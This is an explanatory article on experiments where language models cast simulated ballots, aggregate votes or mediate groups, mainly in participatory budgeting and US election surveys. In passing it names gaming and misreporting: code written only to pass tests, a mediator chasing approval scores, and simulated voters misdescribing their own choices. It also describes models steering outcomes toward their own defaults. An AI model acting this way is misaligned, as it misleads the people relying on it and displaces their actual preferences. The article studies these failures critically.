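# Experiments with language models as vote aggregators, allocators and consensus mediators

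## The roles a language model can be given in a group decision, and how its results are judged

A group decision turns the preferences of several people into one result, such as a winning candidate, a budget or a joint statement. The members form opinions and mark ballots. Other steps have long been left to fixed procedures, such as a formula for counting votes, or to officials, such as a chairperson who drafts a text the group can accept. Since about 2023, researchers have tried giving some of these steps to large language models (LLMs), programs trained on large amounts of text to write replies to instructions in ordinary language.

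Studies of "LLM voting" give the model very different amounts of control. In many of them, the model only fills in ballots, and a long-established formula picks the winner. So it helps to identify which step the model performed in each experiment and who or what performed the rest.

### Four roles

A stand-in voter is a model that fills in a ballot on behalf of a particular person, or in imitation of one. *Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024) prompted models with a persona for each voter, which described traits such as age, education, political views and project preferences, and asked for the ballot that voter would cast. It then counted the ballots with standard voting formulas, as did a laboratory study with simulated voters in Zurich. The model produces the ballots but has no influence on how they are counted.

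When a model stands in for one voter, researchers can check it fairly directly by comparing its choices with that person's preferences. Gudiño-Rosero (2026) points out in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* that this check isn't available when a model represents a whole group, such as a political party. The model must then merge differing views, and no single person's ballot shows whether it merged them well.

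An aggregator is a model or formula that merges many people's preferences into one group choice. Damle and Faltings (2025), in *LLMs for Resource Allocation*, gave models the votes of real people and told the models to select projects by a stated rule. The voters supplied the preferences, the experimenters supplied the rule, and the models only applied it. If the instruction names no rule, the model also chooses the rule. Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making*, reviewed 52 systems in which several language-model agents work together, and found that most of them either appoint one agent to decide for the rest or count first choices. They call the one-agent arrangement dictatorial even when the deciding agent reads all the ballots first, because it still makes its own decision.

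An allocator decides how much of a limited resource each recipient gets. There may be no ballots. In that case, the experimenter describes a sum of money and some recipients, and the model divides the money among them. The model decides the outcome and, unless someone gives it a standard, also chooses what counts as a good division.

A mediator produces text, either by writing statements for a group or by guiding its discussion toward agreement, as the Habermas Machine does for small groups. Members can usually reject what it writes, but this is a weaker safeguard than it seems because they can only accept or reject the drafts they are shown.

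One model can have two roles at once. In one condition, Damle and Faltings removed the votes and gave the model only each voter's age, sex and education. The model had to predict the voters' preferences and choose the projects, so a poor result could come from either step.

In all four roles, someone other than the group members also influences the outcome. This is the operator, the organisation that deploys the model, such as a city or a firm that runs online consultations for cities. The operator writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any user speaks to it. In *Claude's Constitution*, the AI company Anthropic's description of how its Claude models should behave, Askell and Carlsmith list both operators and users among the parties on whose behalf a model acts. Users may never see the system prompt. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, notes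 that Anthropic publishes its own system prompts for Claude while other AI laboratories keep theirs private, and that such prompts can change rapidly.

### Participatory budgeting and two ways to count

Many of the experiments use participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on which projects a public budget pays for. It began in the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre in 1989, and Smart Cities Dive reported in May 2026 that more than 11,000 communities had used it. Polish law requires large cities to put at least 0.5% of each year's budget to such a vote. Residents propose projects, the city assigns each a cost, and voters then typically approve a handful. This suits researchers because the projects have descriptions and prices, and the ballots are real. Faliszewski, Flis and colleagues (2023), in *Participatory Budgeting*, released Pabulib, a public library of these ballots that began with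 more than 650 elections.

Most cities count the ballots with a rule called utilitarian greedy. It goes through the projects from most to least supported and funds each one that fits the remaining money. Support can be measured by total votes or by votes per unit of cost.

The method of equal shares divides a budget *b* equally among *n* voters, and each voter can spend their share, *b*/*n*, only on projects they support. A project is affordable if its supporters together have enough money left to cover its cost. They split the cost as evenly as they can, and if a supporter has too little left, that supporter pays whatever remains and the others make up the difference. Formally, each supporter *i* pays either the money *i* has left or α times the benefit *i* gets from the project, whichever is smaller. For each affordable project, the rule finds the α at which these payments add up to the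 cost. It then funds the project with the lowest α, subtracts the payments and repeats until no project is affordable. *An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam* (2023) describes the same procedure as voters forming coalitions to buy projects.

Suppose ten voters have a budget of 100.

| Project | Cost | Supporters | Utilitarian greedy | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | voters 1 to 6 | funded | funded |
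| B | 50 | voters 1 to 6 | funded | not funded |
| C | 40 | voters 7 to 10 | not funded | funded |

The greedy rule funds A and B, which have six votes each, and this uses up the budget. Ranking by votes per unit of cost gives the same result, since A and B score 0.12 and C scores 0.10. Under equal shares, every voter starts with 10. A and B tie. If A is funded first, its six supporters pay 8.33 each and keep 1.67 each, or 10 in all, which is far short of the 50 that B costs. The four supporters of C pay 10 each, so C is funded. This spends 90 in total and leaves 10 unspent.

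Unspent money is a much larger problem in real elections. Faliszewski and colleagues found that equal shares on its own spent an average of 32% of the available funds in citywide elections and 50% in district elections. *Method of Equal Shares with Bounded Overspending* (2024) reports an average of 45%. Cities therefore add a completion step. A common one repeatedly raises every voter's starting share by one unit and reruns the method until another increase would exceed the real budget, then spends what is left by the greedy rule. With this step, Faliszewski and colleagues raised spending to 99.9% in citywide elections and 95% in district elections.

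In the example, the projects funded by greedy have twelve supporters in total, counting a voter once for each funded project they support, and those funded by equal shares have ten. But greedy leaves four people without any funded project they support, while equal shares leaves out nobody. Faliszewski and colleagues found the same trade-off at full scale. Greedy gave voters more on average, measured by the money spent on projects they support, while equal shares spread influence over the spending considerably more evenly. In the Swiss town of Aarau, according to *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises?* (2024), equal shares funded 17 projects, ten more than greedy would have.

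### What the people who delegate want

The intended objective of a delegated decision is what the people who delegate it want it to achieve, whether or not they have written it down. A council that asks a model to choose projects, for example, may want the most popular projects or something for every neighbourhood. Such aims are hard to measure, so experimenters and developers usually score a model on a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in such as predicted approval of a statement.

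Askell and Carlsmith illustrate the gap with a user who asks a model to edit some code so that the tests stop failing. The model could write code that handles only the tests, so that they all pass but the program still does not work. They want the model to infer that the user probably wants working code, and to tell the user if it cannot find a real solution. They also distinguish a person's immediate request and final goals from "background desiderata", which are standards so obvious to the person that they would not think to mention them. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, likewise calls for models that understand human intentions well enough to use judgment in situations their instructions do not cover.

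That advice fits a single user better than a group. A user who gave a vague instruction can clarify it, but ten voters who disagree about what a fair budget is may have no shared intention for the model to find. The council that wrote the instruction may never have agreed on what is fair either.

### Five ways a result can diverge

When a model's choice departs from the intended objective, the remedy depends on the cause. The examples below are invented and use projects A, B and C from above where possible.

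| Divergence | What happens | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution error | The model fails to carry out a clearly stated rule. | Told to fund projects by votes within a budget of 100, the model funds all three and spends 140. | Compute the correct answer separately and compare. |
| Sensitivity to irrelevant features | The choice changes with something that should not matter. If that is an option's place in a list, it is an order effect. | The model funds C when C heads the list and leaves it out when C comes last. | Shuffle the list or rename the projects, and keep everything else the same. |
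| Default value | The instruction leaves the standard open and the model applies one of its own. | Told to "choose fairly", the model funds A and C, while the council meant the most votes. | State the standard and see whether the choice follows it. |
| Proxy success | The model scores well on the measurable stand-in and misses the aim. | A mediator scored on approval writes that the park should suit everyone; all ten members approve, and the quarrel goes on. | Measure the aim in another way, for instance by asking members a month later what they agreed to. |
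| Steering | The model, or whoever instructs it, shifts the group's outcome in one direction. | The system prompt mentions that the mayor likes cycle paths, and every draft leans toward cycle paths. | Rerun the same opinions with the opposite instruction and with none. |

The cause of a single odd result is seldom clear. If a model told to choose fairly funds A and C, it may be applying a default value, but C may also have been listed first, or the operator may have hinted at C. Shuffling the list is an easy first test, since a choice that changes with the order is poor evidence of any value. The next test is to state the rule explicitly. If the model still funds A and C when told to go strictly by votes, it has made an execution error.

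Default values are easy to overlook because the instructions often sound complete. One system prompt in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) instructs an agent that represents a group of other agents to "synthesize the collective input of all agents into a single, coherent conclusion". The prompt doesn't specify whether four agents who agree should outweigh one with a better argument, so the model has to decide.

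Default values and steering can overlap. Default values are the standards a model applies when its instructions leave the choice open, and steering is any shift in the group's outcome, whatever the cause. A model with a mild preference for compromise may do little harm in one meeting, but if it mediates thousands, the preference pushes them all the same way, and nobody reading a single transcript would notice.

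### Yardsticks, and how each can mislead

To find any of these divergences, a researcher must compare the model's result with something else. Studies of stand-in voters mostly use human choices, and count the model's ballot as good if it matches the one the person cast. But a raw matching rate can make the model look better than it is. Gudiño-Rosero used data from the 2022 Brazilian presidential election, in which volunteers chose between pairs of policies from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro. The study compared six fine-tuned models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, with a crude "bundle rule", which assumes that left-wing voters always pick Lula's proposals and right-wing voters always pick Bolsonaro's. The models predicted individual choices more accurately than this rule, and that margin is more informative than the accuracy alone. Matching totals can also mislead, because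 the count stays correct when a model swaps two people's votes and so gets both ballots wrong.

A deeper problem with judging models against human choices is that a vote is imperfect evidence of what would serve the voter. Political theorists distinguish a delegate, who votes as constituents would, from a trustee, who votes for what they judge to be in the constituents' interest. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku in both roles. GPT-4o wrote 100 biographies of imaginary Americans. As a delegate, each model predicted how each person would vote on a policy. As a trustee, it estimated on a scale from 0 to 100 how well off the person would be after a yes and after a no. In one version, it made these estimates for each of six five-year periods. The researchers multiplied the estimate for period *t*, counting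 from zero, by α to the power *t*, added the six results for each option and chose the option with the higher total. An α near 1 gives the distant future almost full weight. To learn each model's default stance, the researchers also asked for its view of every policy with no persona in the prompt.

On policies where experts largely agree, the long-term trustee's votes generally moved toward the experts' view; support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. On contested policies, the votes moved toward the model's own default. GPT-4o's votes agreed with that default 63% of the time as delegate and 83% as trustee, and Claude Sonnet's 57% and 72%. The shift was largest for Republican profiles, from 19% to nearly 62% across the models. A model's vote that differs from a person's may serve that person's interests better or may replace their opinion with the model's, and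 the rate at which the votes match can't show which has happened. This experiment couldn't show it either, because the voters were imaginary and had no real votes or interests.

The natural way to judge an aggregator is to compare its result with a formula's output, as Damle and Faltings did when they compared their models' selections with those of an algorithm that maximises total benefit. This detects execution errors well, provided that the formula is the one the model was supposed to follow. In the example above, a model that funds A and C agrees completely with equal shares but agrees with greedy on only one project of two. A formula's output also depends on things other than voters' preferences, and a model that matches the output exactly reproduces that dependence. In *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World*, Fairstein, Benadè and Gal (2023) had 1,800 participants vote in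 four controlled budgeting elections. They found that greedy results were highly sensitive to the ballot format and to how many people took part, while equal shares stayed stable even when most people did not vote.

Studies of mediators rely on participants' approval, which depends heavily on the question they are asked. Rosenfeld and Talmon (2021), in *What Should We Optimize in Participatory Budgeting?*, asked 100 students in Israel and Poland to play the manager of a shopping mall with five stores and a grant to spend. In each of five cases, the students chose among five sets of projects, each generated by a different formula. Their most frequent choice, at 37% in Israel and 41% in Poland, was the set that maximised the product of the stores' gains, a formula that favours balance because one very small gain makes the whole product small. When they then ranked the principles behind their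 choices, they put the largest total gain first. Only 14 of the Israeli students and 7 of the Polish ones gave rankings close to the choices they had just made. Rosenfeld and Talmon allow that their wording of the principles may explain part of the mismatch. Even so, a model trained to produce outcomes that these students would pick would learn something different from a model trained on the principles they endorsed, although both would be based on the students' approval.

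Average approval scores also hide minorities. If each of the ten voters rated a budget by how many of their projects it funded, the greedy result would average 1.2 and the equal-shares result 1.0, even though the greedy result leaves four voters with nothing.

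## Simulated voters in a Zurich participatory budgeting experiment

In March 2023, 180 students at Zurich's two major universities voted on how to spend a fictional city budget of CHF 60,000. In *LLM Voting*, Yang, Dailisan and colleagues (2024) put the same vote to two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Meta's open model LLaMA-2 70B, and compared their ballots with the students'. Each model filled in ballots for 180 simulated voters. Newer models have replaced both, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems, but researchers have since looked for several of the same failures in newer models.

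### The projects and the ballots

The students chose among 24 projects, such as bike lanes, night buses and a festival for children. Each of four districts had two nature, two culture and two transport projects. In every pair, one project cost CHF 5,000 and the other CHF 10,000, so the budget could pay for six to twelve projects. According to *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023), the account of the original experiment, only 16 of the students had already heard of participatory budgeting. The students could earn up to CHF 20 extra, depending on how much money their chosen projects won.

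Yang and colleagues used four ballot formats from that experiment:

- **Approval:** select any number of projects.
- **5-approval:** select exactly five.
- **Cumulative:** distribute 10 points among the projects.
- **Ranked:** put five projects in order. The top one gets 5 points, the next 4, and so on down to 1.

The prompt described the model as a university student in Zurich and instructed it to think about which projects it would personally like to see funded. It then listed the projects and gave the voting instructions the students had read. The model answered in text, and a program extracted the project numbers. In the basic version, all 180 simulated voters received the same prompt, so their votes differed only because of randomness in how the model generates text.

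### Two measures of agreement

To compare group results, the researchers ranked the projects by total votes or points and calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how similar two rankings are. It looks at every possible pair of items and checks whether both rankings put them in the same order:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose the students rank four projects A, B, C, D, and a model ranks them A, C, D, B. Four projects make six pairs. Both rankings put A above B, C and D, and C above D, so they agree on four pairs. They disagree on the order of B and C and of B and D. Tau is therefore (4 − 2) / 6, or 0.33. Identical rankings score 1, exactly reversed rankings score −1, and unrelated rankings score about 0.

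The 24 projects form 276 pairs, and tau weights them equally. Swapping the two least popular projects, which no city would fund, lowers the score as much as a swap that decides which project gets the last of the money.

Yang and colleagues compared individual ballots using Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of projects that appear on both ballots by the number that appear on at least one. If two voters each pick five projects and have two in common, the ballots contain eight different projects and the similarity is 2/8, or 0.25. Two ballots filled in at random would average about 0.13. The researchers measured how varied a group's votes were using the Jaccard distance, which is one minus the similarity.

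### What the models voted for

On 5-approval ballots, GPT-4's ranking had a tau of 0.39 with the students' ranking, so the two rankings put about 70% of pairs in the same order. LLaMA-2's ranking had a tau of −0.04, no better than a random ranking.

Each model had strong leanings that the students did not share. GPT-4 gave free bike-repair workshops more than five times the share of votes that the students did, and it gave almost none to the children's festival. LLaMA-2 gave that festival nearly eleven times the students' share. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers suggested that LLaMA-2 may associate "kids" with the "university student" in the prompt. These leanings are default values in the sense of the previous section, because the prompt asked for a personal preference without supplying one.

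Both models also chose cheap projects more often than the students did. Yang and colleagues see this as a possible strength, since a model could help voters pay attention to cost. But choosing the cheaper of two projects shows good judgement only if it offers better value, which the experiment did not measure. The order of the list could also explain the result. In every pair of projects from the same district and category, the CHF 5,000 project came first, so a model that tended to pick the first of two similar adjacent projects would have favoured the cheaper one even if it ignored cost.

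### Changing the ballot format

A voter with stable preferences should favour roughly the same projects whatever the ballot format. The students' group results were the most consistent across the four formats, at 0.81, followed by GPT-4's at 0.71 and LLaMA-2's at 0.45. The comparison favours the students somewhat, because the same people used all the formats one after another and could remember their earlier choices.

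The published sample ballots show that a model's votes could differ greatly between ballot formats. GPT-4's agent 0 approved the cheaper transport project in each of the four districts, all of them about cycling, but included none of the four among the five projects on its ranked ballot.

LLaMA-2 also sometimes assigned more than the allowed 10 points on cumulative ballots. The students could not make this mistake because their voting screen enforced the total. The researchers rescaled the points so that every ballot carried equal weight.

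Another error was harder to correct. On one ranked ballot, LLaMA-2 listed five projects from different parts of the list and renumbered them from 1 to 5. The open-air swimming area, project 7 on the official list, became number 2, the official number of a scheme for gardens around train stations. A program that reads only the numbers would record votes for the wrong projects. LLaMA-2 was also least consistent on ranked ballots, and mistakes like this may be part of the reason.

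### Reversing the list and the numbers

Yang and colleagues then tested two changes that should not matter, reversing the order of the projects in one test and their ID numbers in the other. Reversing the list changed LLaMA-2's ranking so much that tau fell to −0.2, meaning that more pairs of projects were in opposite order than in the same order. Reversing the ID numbers changed GPT-4's ranking more than reversing the list did.

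The researchers found no significant evidence for the obvious explanation, a primacy effect, which is a general preference for items near the top of a list. Earlier research had found one in ChatGPT. Such an effect would make projects near the top tend to win, and reversing the list would favor the projects at the other end. But a project's rank was not significantly correlated with its ID number for the students or for either model in any version of the list.

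The order of the projects changed the results without consistently helping those at the top. The paired layout may explain why. If a model tends to choose the first of two similar projects, it would pick the safe bike paths in the normal list, where they come just before the night buses, and the night buses in the reversed list. If this happened in all twelve pairs, the ranking would change a great deal, but the winners would be spread evenly through the list. The study did not identify the actual mechanism.

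The correlation test was also fairly weak. It detects only a steady rise or fall from one end of the list to the other, so it would miss a preference for both ends. With 24 projects, a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to be statistically significant. LLaMA-2's reached 0.33 with the reversed list, so a moderate position preference remains possible.

Reading individual ballots could not have revealed the list's effect on the votes, because a single ballot doesn't show what the model would have chosen from a different list. Many ballots also came with a sensible reason. GPT-4's agent 0, for example, explained that cycling projects would make students' daily lives healthier and more convenient, which is a good reason to vote for a bike lane wherever it appears in the list. The effect appeared only when the researchers added up 180 ballots from each version and compared the totals.

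Every student saw the projects in the same order on every screen, so we don't know how a different order would have affected their votes. People are subject to order effects too, and the students' ranking may reflect one. The experiment therefore shows that the models were unstable, but not that they were less stable than the students.

### Attempts to make the votes more human

The most successful fix was to give each simulated voter a persona based on one student's survey answers. Each persona included the student's district, favourite type of project, and how much the student cared about location, project type and cost. For instance, one persona was a student from the Nord district who strongly preferred transport projects and did not care about cost.

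| Tau with the students' ranking | Without persona | With persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | −0.04 | 0.12 |

With personas, GPT-4 put about 77% of pairs in the same order as the students, up from 70% without them. Some improvement was to be expected, since the personas contained the students' own stated preferences. It is harder to judge how much the language model added, because a simple formula could also have predicted votes from the survey answers, and the researchers left that comparison for later work.

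The personas also made the votes too predictable. On average, the students gave nearly half of their votes to projects in their own district and favourite category, and GPT-4 with personas gave these projects an even larger share. Yang and colleagues conclude that the students also considered other people's interests, while the models voted more selfishly. That may be true, but a student might also support a project elsewhere because a friend lives there or because it sounds fun. The personas leave out such details, so the model can use only the district, category and cost.

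Newer models still rely too heavily on personas. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini to simulate 14,000 respondents, each based on a real participant in the European Social Survey, and compared their answers to 15 attitude questions with the real participants' answers. Measured on the same scale, the personas accounted for 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the models' answers as in the real people's. The models were fairly good at giving the typical answer for a certain kind of person, but the correlation between their answers and those of the matching individual was only 0.26 to 0.28. More detail may not solve this. When the researchers removed the most influential fact from a persona, the second most influential took its place on 13 of the 15 questions. Majumdar and colleagues tested personas on a larger scale,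 with ballots for absent voters.

Yang and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to reason about its preferences before showing it the projects, so that it could not choose first and invent a justification afterwards. This did not bring the individual ballots or the overall ranking closer to the students'. Some of the explanations were also inaccurate. One simulated voter from Nord wrote that four of its five choices were in its home district, when only two were. Another, from West and with a strong preference for culture, chose five of the six projects in West and described the selection as strongly focused on culture, though only two of the projects were cultural.

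The last attempted fix was to change the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. At 0, the model almost always picks the most likely next word, and higher values give less likely words a better chance. The researchers tested values from 0 to 2. Both models matched the students' ranking best at 1, but the models' votes were concentrated on too few projects. The votes were as varied as the students' only at 2, where they were also more random and less accurate.

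This trade-off is not surprising, because students disagree based on where they live and what they like, whereas a high temperature scatters votes at random. Rerunning the model doesn't reproduce human variety either. Suchecki and Florès found that the variation between repeated answers from the same persona was only 12% of the variation in people's answers that the persona could not explain.

The Zurich experiment compared simulated voters with students voting in a fictional programme. The students' average age and interests are unlikely to resemble those of the city as a whole, so a model that reproduced their ranking perfectly might still misrepresent older residents or families.

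### Order effects in newer models

The closest recent equivalent is an experiment on song recommendations. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) assigned personas with favourite music genres to 13 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each simulated listener chose four songs from a list of 48 titles, read the lyrics, and then decided which to recommend. When the titles were in random order, most models chose about equally often from every part of the list. People in an earlier experiment with a similar design showed a stronger position bias.

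That is encouraging but not enough, because LLaMA-2 also had no clear preference for the top of the list in the Zurich experiment, yet its ranking changed completely when the list was reversed. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026) confirms that favoring certain positions and ranking inconsistently are separate problems. In its tests of models that rank recommendations, reducing the average advantage of certain positions did not by itself make the rankings reliable.

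The size of the effect depends heavily on whether the question has a correct answer. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models four-option exam questions and moved the correct answer between positions. GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by only 3.6 percentage points in English when it answered directly, and models that reason at length before answering were almost unaffected. But the effect was often larger in other languages, and GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 20.8 points in Chinese. A city that votes in another language should therefore not rely on English test results.

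A budget vote has no correct answer, and the order of the options affects models more on questions of that kind. Yazan (2026), in *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, asked models which of two personal qualities they would rather improve, with reasoning switched off. Swapping the two options changed 46.2% of the choices made by Claude Sonnet 5 and 18.8% of those made by GPT-5.6 Terra. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), models chose between software tools, and order likewise mattered most when the descriptions gave them no reason to prefer either one. Personas may therefore reduce order effects, because they give the model something else to base its choice on. This could help explain the good results in the song experiment.

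Position bias also varies between models, so a city could not correct for it with a single adjustment. When two tools had neutral descriptions, models from OpenAI and DeepSeek chose the first in 80% to 97% of trials, while Claude chose it in 21%. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) found in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* that the bias can change direction within one product line. A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured products in the bottom row of a shopping page, and the official release favoured the top row. Telling models to ignore position made little difference.

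Longer lists bring back the preference for early items. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) gave open models between 5 and 160 options, only one of which was correct. The models favoured early options more as the list grew, and reversing the index numbers did not remove this bias. Step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy but left most of the bias in place. Many cities have more projects on the ballot than the 24 in Zurich, so the Zurich list may have been a relatively easy test.

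### Shuffling and averaging

The standard remedy for the effect of list order is to shuffle the list and combine the results. The simplest version gives each simulated voter a different random order, so that no project benefits from its position throughout the vote. Hashemi and colleagues did this in the part of their song experiment where simulated listeners could not see each other's choices. When they randomly split each model's 1,440 listeners into two groups, both groups recommended almost the same songs.

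The individual ballots may still be arbitrary, which matters if each one is supposed to represent a particular person. Stabilising a single ballot requires having the model fill it in several times, with the projects in different orders, and averaging the results. Lin and colleagues found that combining answers from several shuffled lists raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points with 160 options. Splitting the list into small groups and choosing in stages worked about as well. Both methods require more computation.

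The benefit is smaller when a model has little bias. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), models graded texts using a list of possible scores. Balancing the order of the scores improved agreement with human graders in 8 of 12 comparisons, mainly for the models with the strongest bias. It never detectably reduced agreement.

Averaging can also hide a model's lack of any real preference. If a model always votes for the first of two parks, and each park is listed first on half of the ballots, each gets 50% of the votes and the public appears evenly divided. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) warns about this problem in tests of AI shopping assistants. Yazan's method reveals it by asking every question in both orders and recording a tie when the answers conflict. A city could do the same and publish the number of ties with the result.

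Shuffling the project list removes only the effects of the order in which projects appear. If a model favours cycling projects wherever they are listed, it will still favour them after shuffling.

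## AI ballots cast for absent voters in Aarau and in US elections

In 2023, the Swiss town of Aarau let residents decide how to spend CHF 50,000. Majumdar and colleagues used the ballots to study what would happen if language models voted on behalf of people who stay at home. They also had models vote on behalf of thousands of Americans in three presidential elections. A first version of the study appeared in 2024, and *EPJ Data Science* published the final version in February 2026.

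### The voters and the models

| Vote | Options | People simulated | Human ballots |
|---|---|---|---|
| US presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020 | 2 candidates | 17,010 | one vote each, as reported in a survey |
| Aarau survey before the budget vote | 5 hypothetical projects | 3,314 | a single choice, then approvals, then scores |
| Aarau budget vote | 33 projects | 505 | 10 points spread over at least three projects |

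In Aarau, 1,703 people voted on the budget, and 505 of them had also answered a survey. The survey supplied the details for their personas, including age, education, political views, favourite types of project and the groups they thought should benefit. The American personas listed traits such as race, age, ideology, party and church attendance.

Six language models filled in ballots for the Aarau personas: GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3 8B. Three of them also filled in ballots for the US elections. Newer models have since replaced all six. For comparison, the researchers trained a conventional neural network to predict ballots from the same personal details.

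The study reports more than 50,000 personas and 363 elections, but both numbers count the same voters or votes more than once. Three models each voted on behalf of the same 17,010 Americans, which makes 51,030 personas. The 363 elections are recounts of the five votes in the table, each with a different combination of model, persona details, ballot format and counting rule. The findings on budgets therefore all come from one town, Aarau.

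### Counting pairwise matches

Majumdar and colleagues compared a model's ballot with a person's by breaking each ballot down into pairs of options. An approved project ranks above one that the voter did not approve, and a project with more points ranks above one with fewer. Ties don't count. They used the person's ballot as the reference and described the score in words, without giving a formula. It is most naturally read as the share of the person's pairwise preferences that also appear on the model's ballot.

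Suppose a resident in the Aarau survey approves the litter bins and the park, and the model approves the park and the bike lanes. The other two projects are activities for the elderly and counselling at a school.

1. The resident's ballot contains six preferences, because the bins and the park each beat the three projects that the resident did not approve.
2. The model's ballot also contains six, because the park and the bike lanes each beat the other three.
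3. The two ballots share only two of these preferences, the park over the activities for the elderly and the park over the counselling.
4. The score is 2/6, or 33%.

With two candidates there is only one pair, so the average score is the share of voters whose choice the model got right. The researchers compared election results the same way, treating every winning project as preferred to every losing one.

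The expected score from random guessing depends heavily on the number of options. A coin toss gets a two-way choice right half the time. Approving two of five projects at random would match 30% of the preferences of a person who also approved two. With 33 projects and three approvals each, random ballots would match only about 8.5%.

### Poor ballots, better results

On average, the models matched 84.5% of choices in the US elections, 28% of the preferences on the Aarau survey ballots, and 5.7% of those on the actual budget ballots. Agreement dropped partly because a match becomes less likely as options are added. But the two Aarau figures are about what random ballots would score. This comparison is rough, because the chance level varies with the ballot format and the number of projects on each ballot, and the researchers used the neural network, rather than random ballots, as their benchmark.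 The AI ballots did contain some information about the voters, since agreement fell by 18.1% when the researchers left the residents' project preferences out of the personas, more than when they left out any other kind of detail.

The US figure is well above the 50% expected from chance, but a simple rule would also do well. The personas stated each voter's party, so the rule could give every Democrat's vote to the Democratic candidate and every Republican's to the Republican. The elections had also taken place years before the models voted, and the models' training text very likely described how different groups had voted. No such descriptions would exist for a future election or a budget vote on new projects.

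The neural network did slightly better than the language models, by 1.7% on individual ballots and 2.9% on election results. It was trained on real ballots, while the language models received no examples. These results suggest that a city with such data would gain little from using a language model instead, though a city holding its first vote couldn't train the network.

Surprisingly, the winning projects matched much better than the ballots did. When the researchers counted the Aarau ballots with proportional rules, agreement with the winners chosen by the human ballots was about 70%, which was 31.6% higher than under utilitarian greedy. The two proportional rules were equal shares and Phragmén's sequential rule, in which voters receive money at a steady rate and buy a project as soon as its supporters can afford it.

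### When errors cancel out

A total can be right even if many of the individual ballots are wrong. Suppose 1,000 people vote, 520 for candidate A and 480 for candidate B, and a model predicts 850 of the votes correctly. The predicted result depends on how the 150 errors are split between A's voters and B's voters.

| A's voters recorded for B | B's voters recorded for A | Simulated votes for A | Winner |
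|---|---|---|---|
| 78 | 72 | 514 | A |
| 50 | 100 | 570 | A |
| 100 | 50 | 470 | B |

Accuracy is 85% in every row. In the first row, the errors nearly cancel, so the total is close to correct. In the last row, the errors favor B, and the wrong candidate wins. Adding more voters reduces the effect of random errors but not of errors that favor one candidate, because the new voters' errors favor the same candidate.

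Two members of the same team have since tested which kind of error newer models make. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 8B vote for respondents from the same three US election surveys, this time without telling the models which party each person supported. In the 2020 data, both models got about 85% of votes right. Their totals also looked close, with Claude's Democratic share off by 3.1 percentage points and Llama's by 1.4.

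The errors within groups were much larger than the errors in the totals. In all three elections, Claude underestimated the Democratic share among men by 8.5 to 10.6 points and overestimated it among women by 3.3 to 8.6 points. These errors partly cancelled in the total, but they made the gap between men and women about three times its actual size. Both models also underestimated Democratic support among people with at most a high school education.

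For more than 99% of respondents, Claude gave the same vote in all five runs, so a majority vote over the runs repeated its mistakes. When Qi and colleagues told Claude only a voter's gender, it gave every man's vote to one candidate and every woman's to the other.

Leaving gender out of the full profile reduced Claude's largest gender-group error by 42%, and leaving out education reduced its largest education-group error by 64%, in both cases without a significant loss of accuracy. But leaving out race moved Claude's estimate of the Democratic share among Black voters from within one point of the real figure to 18.5 points below it. Removing information about voters does not always make a model treat groups more fairly, so each detail needs its own test.

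Instructing Claude to be fair could also make its estimates less accurate. When told to avoid under-representing the preferences of each voter's racial or ethnic community, Claude overestimated Democratic support among Native American voters in 2020 by 25.8 points, compared with 12.4 points without the instruction. The exact figures are uncertain because only 89 respondents belonged to this group, but Claude's largest error for any racial group also more than doubled with the instruction in the 2012 data.

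Simulating far more people doesn't remove a shared lean either. *General Decision Models* (2026) used SII-Decision-27B, a model specialised for decision-making, to simulate about 330,000 voters in the 2024 US presidential election. The model predicted state results as accurately as ordinary language models did, but it had the same kind of partisan lean and made errors in the vote shares. Most states are not close, so a model can lean several points toward one party and still predict most of the winners.

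### Whether proportional rules make results resilient

Majumdar and colleagues conclude that proportional rules protect an election from the models' mistakes. The results partly support this, but errors cancelling out is only part of the explanation. Equal shares also makes it easy for cheap projects to win, whether people or models fill in the ballots.

In Aarau, a few supporters could fund a low-cost project. Dividing the CHF 50,000 budget equally among 1,703 voters gave each about CHF 29. The public herb garden cost CHF 800, so 28 supporters could pay for it if they had not yet spent their money on other projects. The water playground cost CHF 25,000 and needed 852. A model could get most residents' votes wrong and still produce 28 ballots supporting the herb garden.

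Majumdar and colleagues also attribute this stability to the voting rule and the project prices, since it appeared in a test without AI. When they removed 80% of the human voters at random, without replacing them, equal shares still kept about 83% of the original winners. With half the voters missing, an average of 1.9 projects entered or left the winning set under equal shares, compared with 3.6 under greedy.

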